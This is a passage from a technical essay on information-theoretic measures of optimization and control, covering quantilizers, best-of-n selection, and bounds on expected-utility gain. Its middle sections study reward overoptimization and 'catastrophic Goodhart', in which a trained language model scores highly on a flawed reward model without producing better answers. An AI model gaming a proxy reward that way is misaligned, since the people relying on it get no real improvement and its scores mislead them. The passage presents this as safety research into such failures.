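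Infinite scores are awkward for a measure of achievement because an agent that makes sure a fair coin lands heads would score higher than one that achieves a one-in-a-million result 99 per cent of the time. With the arguments reversed, the first agent scores 1 bit and the second about 19.7. The reversed measure also agrees with Yudkowsky's score whenever an agent guarantees the best outcome, since both equal minus the logarithm of that outcome's default probability. The next section covers what the reversed measure implies about how far expected utility can rise.

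<br>

But Garrabrant's order has an advantage when the default rules out the better outcome. If a door always stays locked by default and a locksmith opens it half the time, she scores 1 bit. In the reversed version, she would score infinity even if she opened it only once in a thousand attempts.

The formula for OP⁺ gives zero to every action that lowers expected utility. To measure losses, *Optimisation Measures* subtracts the smallest disturbance that would restore expected utility to its default level:

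OP⁻ = min D(Q‖P′) over all P′ with U(P′) ≥ U(P)

For two equally likely outcomes, an action that lowers the chance of the better one from 50 to 20 per cent scores −0.278 bits, while raising it to 80 per cent scores +0.322. Certain failure scores −1 bit and certain success scores infinity. The scores are asymmetric because the default is the first argument for gains and the second for losses. The formula is meant for accidental damage, and the post suggests a different one for agents that deliberately try to make things worse.

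MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that the combined measure, OP⁺ − OP⁻, meets the first five desiderata if we again exclude constant utilities. It doesn't meet the sixth. If an agent flips a coin to decide whether to leave the default alone or raise the chance of the better outcome to 80 per cent, the overall chance of that outcome is 65 per cent. This scores 0.068 bits, but the average of the two separate scores is 0.161 bits. The measure therefore scores actions but not individual outcomes, as if Shannon's theory defined the entropy of a distribution without defining the surprise of each outcome.

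*Optimisation Measures* mentions weakening convex-linearity to convexity as an alternative to dropping it. A mixture of two actions could then never score more than the average of their scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had not explored this option.

### Several tasks and several steps

None of the seven desiderata corresponds to Shannon's most restrictive axiom, which concerned choices made in stages. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel recognized this gap and thought filling it was the most promising direction for further work. They suggested two possible conditions, that optimization should add up over independent events and that it should add up over successive changes. Under the second, going from P to Q and then from Q to R would score the same in total as going straight from P to R.

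Suppose an agent faces two unrelated tasks and its total utility is the sum of its utilities from each. By the theorem, a measure that meets the first six desiderata divides the gain in expected utility by a scale s. If the agent improves only on the first task, additivity requires the scale for the combined tasks to equal the scale for the first. If it improves only on the second, the combined scale must equal the scale for the second. The two tasks must therefore always have equal scales, but doubling the utilities in the first task doubles only that task's scale. So no measure can satisfy additivity along with the first six desiderata.

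For example, if an agent improves each of two similar tasks by one standard deviation, the combined improvement is only 1.41 standard deviations, because independent variation partly cancels.

Garrabrant's measure isn't additive either. An agent that raises the chance of the better outcome from 50 to 80 per cent in each of two identical tasks scores 0.322 bits on each, or 0.644 in total. When the two tasks are measured together, the score is 0.575 bits, because correlated results can reach the same total expected utility with less disturbance. With the arguments reversed, the combined score is 0.556 bits, exactly twice the separate score of 0.278. But even the reversed measure can fall short of the sum when the tasks differ, since the same total gain may take less disturbance if more of it comes from one task and less from the other.

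The other condition, that the scores for successive steps add up to the score for the whole change, is compatible with the first six desiderata only if the scale does not depend on the default. This allows the gap between the best and worst utilities as the scale but rules out the standard deviation under the default. Garrabrant's measure fails the condition badly. Raising the chance of the better outcome from 50 to 65 per cent and then from 65 to 80 scores 0.068 + 0.088 = 0.156 bits, less than half the score for raising it from 50 to 80 in one step. Dividing the change into enough small steps brings the total as close to zero as we like.

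Economists have studied a similar requirement for gambles. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (2023) considers ways to summarize a gamble by a single number that never falls when the gamble improves and that adds up over independent gambles. The average payoff meets both conditions, but the median isn't additive. If two independent gambles each pay 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, each has a median of 0, but their sum has a median of 1. Monotone additive statistics avoid the conflict described above because they must assign the value c to a guaranteed payoff of c, so all gambles share the same unit. They don't involve a default distribution or an optimizer.

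No published derivation since 2023 appears to add either condition to the desiderata. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* comes closest, since it considers how to total an agent's optimization over time. It uses a reference agent as the default, converts the rank of each successive state into bits, and adds up the bits, possibly giving later states less weight. But it assumes this sum instead of deriving it from axioms, and acknowledges that the result is an ordinary problem of maximizing reward. Altair objected in a comment that we should not total the scores along the way, because only the later states matter once they have been reached.

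## What a bit of optimization costs and what it buys

The axioms in the previous section do not determine a scale for optimization, but some older theorems in probability relate bits to what optimization requires and the gains it produces. Some concern optimization power, and others the relative entropy of an agent's results from the default. Many use natural logarithms, so their answers are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

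### The cost of blind search

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each up or down, and only one setting opens it, so opening it scores 20 bits. Someone who keeps trying random settings will need 1,048,576 attempts on average. In general, matching or beating a result with b bits of optimization power takes an average of 2^b independent draws from the default distribution.

This is an operational theorem, and it holds because an event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. But it applies only when the searcher can do nothing except draw from the default and check the result. Just keeping a list of failed settings reduces the average to about 524,000 attempts, which is half as many, or one bit less.

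A searcher who gets clues can save far more tries. Suppose a dial on the lock shows how many switches are in the right position. We can then change one switch at a time, keep the changes that raise the reading, and open the lock within 21 settings. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* makes a similar point about evolution. Shaking a box of atoms would practically never produce a rabbit, but natural selection keeps useful mutations and builds on them.

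### The chance of matching a record by luck

One good result may be luck, but a long run of them is harder to explain that way. Sanov's theorem, a standard result about repeated random trials, says how much harder. Draw n outcomes independently from the default distribution P. The chance that their average utility reaches some level u, above the default average, is roughly 2^(−nI), where

I = min D(P′‖P) over all P′ with U(P′) ≥ u

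This is Garrabrant's measure with its arguments reversed. (Applying Sanov's theorem to it is a derivation made here, not a published result.) For example, an agent that gets a fair coin to land heads 80 per cent of the time scores 0.278 bits. The chance of matching its record by luck shrinks at a rate that approaches 0.278 bits per flip:

| Flips | Chance of at least 80% heads | Bits per flip |
|---|---|---|
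| 10 | 5.5% | 0.419 |
| 100 | about 1 in 1.8 billion | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁸⁵ | 0.283 |

The same number limits how well an observer who knows the default can detect an optimizer. Suppose the observer's test must recognize, 99 per cent of the time, any agent whose expected utility is at least u. If the trials are independent and have finitely many possible outcomes, the false-alarm rate of the best such test shrinks by I bits per trial as the number of trials grows. This theorem gives the reversed measure an operational meaning.

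A process that chooses at random gets a rate of zero however many tasks it attempts, while its total optimization power keeps growing. Garrabrant's original order, D(P‖P′), has the opposite meaning. It is the rate at which the agent's results become unlikely to resemble the default. This rate is infinite for an agent that never fails, because its record could never look like a fair coin's.

### Best-of-n selection

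Developers often improve a language model's answers by sampling n of them, scoring each with a reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) and keeping the one with the highest score. The default is a single answer from the same model. For years, researchers calculated the relative entropy between the selected answers and the default as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. The formula comes from ranking all possible answers from worst to best. If a fraction u of answers rank below a given one, selection makes that answer nu^(n−1) times as likely, and the formula is the average logarithm of this factor. The result is less than log₂ 16 = 4 bits because the best of 16 answers does not always come from the top sixteenth.

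Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, one better than the other. With 16 samples, the better answer is almost certain to appear, and the relative entropy is just under 1 bit. It never exceeds 1 bit, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

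The formula fails here because the 16 samples contain many duplicates. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the relative entropy by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. If δ is one in a million, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats for n = 16, but 2 nats for n = 1,000, which is about a third of the formula's value. Mroueh (2024) found in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two answers have the same reward.

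Relative entropy and optimization power differ for the same selection. If there are no ties, the best of 16 answers has 4.88 bits of optimization power on average, nearly twice its relative entropy. Part of the difference arises because even a single random draw averages 1.44 bits of optimization power.

### Quantilizers

A highly ranked action can have side effects that the ranking leaves out. The abstract quoted in *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed a more cautious agent, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It then ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion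 to their base probabilities.

With q = 1/16, no action becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most 16 times its base value, even if the designer never thought of that harm. In general, the factor is 1/q, and a quantilizer's relative entropy from the base distribution is log₂(1/q) bits, so each extra bit doubles the limit on expected harm.

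This worst case occurs if all the costly actions are in the top sixteenth, and expected cost then rises by a factor of exactly 16. This gives an operational theorem that the logarithm of the largest factor by which any action's probability rises equals the logarithm of the largest factor by which expected cost can rise. As the post *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility possible when no action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q.

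Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Choosing the best of 16 therefore also multiplies any expected cost by at most 16.

Relative entropy alone provides no such protection. Suppose people take a disastrous action once in a billion times. An agent that takes it 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise acts as people do, has a relative entropy of only 0.218 bits but makes the disaster ten million times as likely. A quantilizer with the same relative entropy could make it at most 1.16 times as likely.

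At 20 bits, the guarantee limits expected cost to about a million times that of the base distribution, which helps only if the base distribution is extremely safe. The guarantee also requires that costs never be negative. If good and bad side effects cancel out in the base distribution, its expected cost is zero, so the bound is also zero, and a quantilizer that happens to choose the actions with bad effects will exceed it.

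### The largest gain for a given relative entropy

Relative entropy does limit how much expected utility can rise, as long as extreme utilities are rare enough by default. The usual condition is that, for every t,

average of e^(t(u − mean)) ≤ e^(t²σ²/2)

Utilities that meet this condition are called sub-Gaussian because their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian distribution. The variance parameter σ² equals the variance for a Gaussian and can be larger than it for other distributions. If an agent's distribution of results has a relative entropy of K nats from the default, the agent gains at most σ√(2K) in expected utility.

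Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof:

1. By a general inequality for relative entropy, t times the gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average on the left of the condition above.
2. That logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2.
3. This holds for every positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes the limit as small as possible and gives σ√(2K).

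Optimization can raise expected utility by at most 1.18σ times the square root of the number of bits, which is 1.18σ for one bit and 5.27σ for 20 bits. Doubling this maximum takes four times as many bits. If an agent had to find its results by blind search, it would need about a million draws for 20 bits and about 10²⁴ for 80.

The bound also means that an action that raises expected utility by g must score at least g²/(2σ²) nats on the reversed version of Garrabrant's measure. For the coin, with utilities of 0 and 1, σ is 1/2. Raising the chance of heads from 50 to 80 per cent must therefore score at least 0.26 bits, and the actual score is 0.278 bits.

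For Gaussian utilities, an agent can reach the limit by weighting each outcome by e to the power of a multiple of its utility. This moves the whole bell curve upwards without changing its shape. The table compares that method with best-of-n selection and a quantilizer, for Gaussian utilities:

| Method | Relative entropy | Gain | Limit on the gain | Largest increase in any expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
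| Best of 16 | 2.65 bits | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 16 times |
| Random choice from the top 1/16 | 4 bits | 1.97σ | 2.35σ | 16 times |
| Exponential weighting | 2.65 bits | 1.92σ | 1.92σ | no limit |

Exponential weighting gets the most utility from its bits, but it gives up the quantilizer's protection against unforeseen costs.

This result is a one-sided bound. Even in the Gaussian case, it is not an operational theorem, because the task is to gain as much as possible within a budget that is itself a relative entropy.

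Mroueh points out that no training algorithm can break the limit, because it depends only on the tails of the default distribution. Fatter tails allow larger gains. For example, if utilities follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, 4 bits can raise the average by 4.47, compared with 2.35 for a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. In the exponential case, the gain grows almost in proportion to the number of bits when that number is large.

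### Heavy tails

The limit disappears when the default distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for any such default, some distribution has an average as high as we like and a relative entropy to the default as close to zero as we like.

The trick is to make an extreme outcome slightly more likely. Suppose that, by default, utility exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³, so its average is 1.5. An agent picks a threshold t and raises the probability that utility exceeds t from 1/t³ to 6/t, changing nothing else.

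| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, default | Chance, agent | Average utility, agent | Relative entropy | Rényi divergence, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 6% | 10.4 | 0.87 bits | 11.8 bits |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.06% | 10.5 | 0.017 bits | 18.5 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0006% | 10.5 | 0.00025 bits | 25.1 bits |

The agent keeps an average of about 10.5 while its relative entropy falls towards zero, because relative entropy averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the agent's own results. When the threshold is a million times higher, a millionth of the probability adds the same amount to the average, while the logarithm rises only slowly.

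Kwa and colleagues studied what happens when the utility being optimized is an imperfect proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, usually with a penalty for relative entropy from the original model. The score is the true value of an answer plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed but the true value is not, the trained model can get an enormous average score with almost no relative entropy from the original, while its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

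Kwa and colleagues found a similar result for an agent that picks at random among answers scoring above some threshold. As the threshold rises, nearly all the answers that pass owe their scores to a huge error, because huge errors are far more common than hugely valuable answers. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the expected true value without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice.

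They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly Gaussian, but for one reward model the scores for random strings of tokens were less clearly so. Searching directly for high-scoring strings did not find an efficient exploit either. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.026. This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for these reward models, although light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Even where the danger exists, the theorem does not show that training would find the harmful policies.

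One remedy is to use a divergence that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(Q‖P) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ q^α p^(1−α)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches relative entropy as α approaches 1. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, the quantity a quantilizer caps. In the table, the order-2 divergence rises as relative entropy falls. If the default utility has a finite standard deviation s, any gain is at most s√(2^D − 1), where D is the order-2 divergence in bits, so a limit on D rules out the trick.

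*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds of this kind for tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. For any order above 1, the gain grows at most in proportion to the divergence raised to the power 1/θ, apart from added constants. This power is the square root of the divergence for Gaussian-like tails (θ = 2) and its square for θ = 1/2. In best-of-n selection, the gain grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ), so heavy tails of this kind make it larger but not unlimited. The paper's experiments gave the rewards heavy tails because common reward models seem light-tailed on ordinary prompts. With these rewards, Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than the usual penalty did.

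### Reward overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

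The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the relative entropy in nats, these formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, αd has the same square-root form as the bound on gains, and βd² is the loss from optimizing an imperfect proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score fell.

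But the amount of optimization at a given relative entropy depended on the method. Reinforcement learning needed far more relative entropy than best-of-n selection, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use relative entropy to compare optimization methods. A model can change its wording in ways that don't affect any reward, which raises relative entropy without optimizing anything. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted by proxy score.

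Later experiments support both the formulas and the warning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the shape of the curve remains uncertain. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that rewards varied answers instead of penalizing distance from the original model. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at levels of relative entropy that the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse. So even with the same method, a safe budget for one model may be too large for another.

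Gao and colleagues fitted curves to a simulation in which one model stands in for people, so the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) overstates their results when it describes them as proof of Goodhart's law. Kwa and colleagues' light-tailed case also shows that the fall in true reward is not inevitable.

Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues have since derived one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent Gaussian variables. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain is then at most

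σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum is the relative entropy budget from the earlier bound. The second comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, so the gain cannot exceed what the best relevant answer among those 2M would provide. Aouad and colleagues also showed that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of the limit.

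If every answer is relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons limit the gain to 3.77σ and 300,000 limit it to 5.16σ, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37 per cent. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the budget beyond 13.3 nats (19.2 bits) does not raise the limit further.

To test the rule, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The first two were too close to tell apart. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M by small but statistically significant margins.

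The theorem explains why the gain stops growing but not why the gold score falls. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, the proxy score is the best possible estimate of each answer's true reward given the comparisons, so a larger budget never lowers the expected true reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from errors in how real reward models learn from their data.

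## How much control a bit of observation allows

The bounds in the previous section limit what an agent gains from a given number of bits, but they do not cover how it becomes able to steer events, which usually requires observing something. Results in cybernetics, control theory and the theory of gambling relate the information an agent receives to what it can then achieve.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

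Suppose a greenhouse faces eight equally likely kinds of weather and its heater has two settings. Under either setting, each kind of weather leads to a different temperature. Even a controller that measures the weather perfectly can bring at most two kinds of weather to the same temperature, so at least four temperatures remain possible. The heater would need eight settings to hold a single temperature.

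W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, generalized this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety. A regulator needs as much variety in its responses as there is variety in the disturbances it has to cancel. In bits,

H(result) ≥ H(disturbance) − I(disturbance; response)

The weather has 3 bits of entropy. A choice between two settings can share at most 1 bit of information with the weather, so the temperature still has at least 2 bits of entropy. Choosing a setting at random would not help, because random choices share no information with the weather.

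The law assumes that different disturbances have different effects under the same response. With thick insulation, several kinds of weather might produce the same temperature, so the controller would need fewer settings.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a bound that allows for such insulation. They compared open-loop controllers, which act without observing the system, with closed-loop controllers, which observe it first. Let X be the system's starting state and C the state of the controller, which determines the action. Then

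ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The left side is how much the closed-loop controller lowers the system's entropy. ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller could achieve from any starting distribution. If every action only rearranges the possible states, ΔH(open) is zero and the bound becomes Ashby's.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gave a second proof, which has three steps:

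1. Once the observation has fixed C, the controller applies one action to the states that remain possible, just as an open-loop controller would.
2. For each value of C, the entropy can therefore fall by at most ΔH(open). On average, the entropy after the action, given C, is at least H(X|C) − ΔH(open).
3. Someone who does not know C is at least as uncertain about the result, so the same minimum applies to the final entropy. Subtracting it from H(X) gives the bound.

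For example, a platform is up or down with equal probability, and a controller can either leave it where it is or move it to the other position. The controller wants it down. An open-loop controller cannot reduce the 1 bit of entropy at all. A closed-loop controller moves the platform whenever its sensor reads "up", with these results:

| Sensor readings that are wrong | Mutual information | Entropy removed | Platform ends down |
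|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 90% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |

The controller reaches the limit in every row. But when the sensor is always wrong, the controller removes all the entropy by always putting the platform in the wrong place. Touchette and Lloyd wrote that the ability to limit a system's entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

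Whether a controller reaches the limit can depend on the starting distribution and on how it uses its readings. If the platform starts down 90 per cent of the time, the sensor with a 10 per cent error rate supplies 0.211 bits. Following the sensor still removes no entropy, because the platform ends down 90 per cent of the time with or without the controller.

In another example from the 2004 paper, a controller measures how far a system has strayed from its target and pushes it back. If the deviations are Gaussian with variance 3 and the sensor adds noise of variance 1, the sensor supplies 1 bit of information about the deviation. Pushing back by the full reading reduces the deviation's entropy by only 0.79 bits, because the controller also adds all the sensor's noise to the system. Pushing back by three quarters of the reading reduces it by the full bit.

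Touchette and Lloyd's summary of the theorem, that each bit of information can improve on open-loop control by at most one bit, holds only when the baseline is the best open-loop result from any starting distribution. The formula uses this unusual baseline. When both kinds of control start from the same distribution, one bit of information can improve the result by more than one bit.

Suppose a dial has four positions and is at 1 or 2 with equal probability. An agent must press one of two buttons. The first keeps the dial at 1 if it is already there, the second moves it from 2 to 1, and the wrong button spins it to a random position. An agent that cannot see the dial raises the dial's entropy from 1 bit to 1.55 bits. An agent that can see it always leaves it at 1, with an entropy of zero, so one bit of observation improves the result by 1.55 bits. The theorem still holds because its baseline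 includes a dial that is certain to start at 1, where even an agent that cannot see it would press the right button.

The bound is also uninformative when some blind action sends every state to the same result, such as an explosion that flattens every building on a site. ΔH(open) then equals the largest possible entropy, and the theorem requires no observation. An agent might still need a lot of information to put up the right building there, but the theorem does not account for this.

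### From entropy to utility

*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to more general, convex costs. Another way to bring in goals starts from the theorem in *Do-Divergence*, a post about Maxwell's demon. The demon is an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door between the two halves of a container.

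The theorem compares an agent with a blind version of itself, which takes each action as often as the agent does but ignores its observations. The relative entropy of the agent's results with respect to the blind version's is at most I(A;O), the mutual information between the agent's actions and observations. This holds because I(A;O) is the relative entropy between the two versions' joint distributions of action and observation, and passing both distributions through the same environment cannot increase their relative entropy.

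A blind demon leaves each molecule equally likely to be on either side, while a perfect one gathers all n molecules on the right. The relative entropy between these results is n bits, so the perfect demon's use of the door must share at least n bits of information with its observations.

We can combine this with the previous section's limit on gains. If the blind version's utilities are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, observation can raise expected utility by at most 1.18σ times the square root of the number of bits. For the platform, if success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, σ is 1/2. The sensor with a 10 per cent error rate supplies 0.531 bits, so the gain can be at most 0.43. The controller actually gains 0.4, by succeeding 90 per cent of the time instead of 50.

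This bound is one-sided, and its baseline is not always the best a blind agent could do. For example, if an agent carries an umbrella on exactly the one day in ten when it rains, its blind version carries one on a random tenth of days, but a sensible person without a forecast might carry one every day.

### Wentworth's question

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. He measured optimization as a kind of capacity. An agent receives a randomly chosen goal and acts to make the result match it, and the score is the largest possible mutual information between goal and result. This resembles empowerment, except that the agent may also observe something that someone looking only at the result does not see. We might expect one bit of observation to add at most one bit to the score.

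dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, reports that the answer turned out to be "arbitrarily many". The counterexample is a lock. An action consists of a password and a long message. If the password is right, the world copies the message into a target region, and otherwise the region stays filled with zeros.

Suppose the password is a single random bit and the message has a million bits. An agent that has to guess the password gets its message through half the time and scores about 500,000 bits, while an agent that sees the password scores a million. One bit of observation therefore adds about 500,000 bits, and a longer message would increase this gain without limit. If the password has 50 bits, seeing it raises the score from about a billionth of a bit to a million bits.

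This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because the theorem concerns the spread of results for a given way of acting, while Wentworth's score counts how many goals the agent can serve. Suppose the agent's one fixed goal is to write a particular million-bit string. An agent that can't see the one-bit password produces the string half the time and zeros the other half, so its result has 1 bit of entropy. An agent that sees the password always produces the string, so seeing it removes exactly 1 bit. The million bits in the result came from the goal, which the agent already had.

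With a 50-bit password, the entropy of the result is almost the same whether the agent succeeds or fails. The blind agent almost certainly gets zeros and the sighted agent certainly gets the string, so both results have an entropy of practically zero. The relative entropy between the two results is 50 bits, which is the most that *Do-Divergence* allows for 50 bits of observation.

Real locks work the same way. Someone who knows the combination to a safe or the password to a bank account can produce large effects with that small amount of knowledge, because other people have already arranged the world to respond to it. dr s tried to work out what this requires in a world that, like microscopic physics, cannot destroy information. A lock in such a world can't overwrite the target region, so it has to swap the message with whatever was there. The simplest lock program also needs two "fuel" bits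 in known states, and using it leaves them in states that later operations can't rely on. The agent's ability to do so much with so little knowledge therefore depends on order that was in the world before it observed anything.

### The data-rate theorem

Control engineers have found a more exact connection between bits and a practical task. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target triples at every step, and outside disturbances then move it by up to half a unit either way. A sensor measures the deviation and sends a message to a controller, which can push the machine by any amount. How many bits per step does the controller need to keep the deviation within fixed limits?

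Suppose the controller knows that the machine's deviation from the target lies in an interval of width L. A message that can take M values cuts the width to L/M. The controller can shift this smaller interval towards the target but cannot shrink it. The deviation then triples and the disturbance widens the interval by 1, so the new width is 3L/M + 1.

- With two possible messages (1 bit), the interval grows by half at each step, plus 1.
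- With three (1.585 bits), it grows by 1 at each step.
- With four (2 bits), it settles at a width of 4, so the machine stays within 2 units of its target.

The controller therefore needs more than log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits per step. Any rate above that is enough if the controller can combine messages from several steps. For example, at 8 bits every five steps, or 1.6 bits per step, it can distinguish 256 cases while the interval grows by a factor of only 243.

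The data-rate theorem extends this to machines that can drift in several independent ways. The rate must exceed the sum of log₂ of every growth factor greater than 1. For factors of 3, 2 and 0.5, the threshold is 2.585 bits per step, because the third deviation shrinks on its own. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter credit Sekhar Tatikonda with showing that an unstable system produces information at this rate, and Nair and others with extending the result to unbounded disturbances.

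In their example, the growth factor is 1.5 and the sensor reports only whether the deviation is positive. The threshold is 0.585 bits, so one bit is enough. The controller pushes by 1.5 units in the opposite direction, and the deviation stays between −2 and 2. They also note that disturbances with a special structure can need fewer bits than the formula gives. If the disturbance is always exactly +1 or −1 and the growth factor is 4, one bit per step is enough, although the formula gives 2.

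This is an operational theorem about control because it gives the exact rate at which a machine can begin to be kept within limits, but it doesn't measure how good the control will be. In the tripling example, 3 bits per step narrow the final interval from 4 to 1.6 and 4 bits narrow it to 1.23, but no number of bits can bring it below 1, the width of the latest disturbance.

Touchette and Lloyd found a similar requirement for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow on average by a factor of 2^λ per step. Their controller kept a standard chaotic system, the logistic map, near a point that it would normally leave. At one setting, λ was 0.59 bits, so by their theorem the controller could not confine the system to an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the sensor's resolution. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller came close to this limit with a sensor that rounded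 its readings, but did clearly worse with one that added Gaussian noise.

### Noisy channels and anytime capacity

The data-rate theorem assumes that every message arrives intact. When the channel is noisy, replacing the rate with Shannon's capacity doesn't work, because reaching capacity depends on long codes, and the deviation grows while the controller waits for a long block to end.

Suppose the sensor sends packets of 1,000 bits to the controller of the tripling machine, and the network loses 20 per cent of them. The capacity is 800 bits per step, about 500 times the threshold. But the chance that the last k packets were all lost is 0.2^k, and over those k steps the squared effect of an earlier disturbance grows by a factor of 9^k. The product, 1.8^k, increases without limit as k grows, so no controller can keep the average squared deviation bounded. A good controller can keep the average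 absolute deviation bounded, because the absolute effect grows by a factor of only 3^k and the product, 0.6^k, shrinks.

Sahai and Mitter showed that the right quantity is anytime capacity. The sender transmits a stream of bits, and the receiver must keep a current guess about every earlier bit. The chance of an error in a bit sent d steps ago must be at most about 2^(−αd), so the guess about each bit becomes more reliable as the bit gets older. The anytime capacity at reliability α is the highest rate at which this is possible.

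An error about an event d steps ago has had d steps to grow. To keep the average η-th power of the deviation bounded in a system with growth factor λ, the channel must therefore support a rate of log₂ λ at a reliability of η log₂ λ. For the tripling machine, bounding the average square (η = 2) requires 1.585 bits per step at a reliability of 3.17. The network that loses a fifth of its packets has a reliability of at most 2.32, which is enough to bound the average size of the deviation (η = 1) but not its average square.

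Sahai and Mitter proved that adequate anytime capacity is necessary, and that it is also sufficient under suitable conditions, for example when the sensor can see what the controller received. Their result shows that stabilizing a machine and sending a stream of bits in this way require the same of a channel. This is again an operational theorem, although nobody has a general formula for anytime capacity as simple as Shannon's maximum of mutual information.

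Shannon also defined a zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can send data without errors, but this is too strict for most control problems. A channel that reverses each bit with a probability of 10 per cent has a zero-error capacity of zero, yet it can still stabilize a slowly growing system on average. When a system has several growth factors, no single number is enough to determine whether a channel can stabilize it, so the second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* uses the region of rates and reliabilities that the channel can support at once.

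### Control capacity

In all these problems, the connection between the sensor and the controller limits control. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) instead considers a controller that observes the system perfectly but has an unreliable actuator. A push of size U has the effect B × U, where B is a new random number at each step. Coding cannot help, because the actuator is a machine with no decoder at the other end.

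They defined control capacity as the fastest rate, in bits per step, at which the controller can shrink a deviation that does not grow by itself. For the η-th power of the deviation, it equals

C = max over d of −(1/η) log₂ E|1 + Bd|^η

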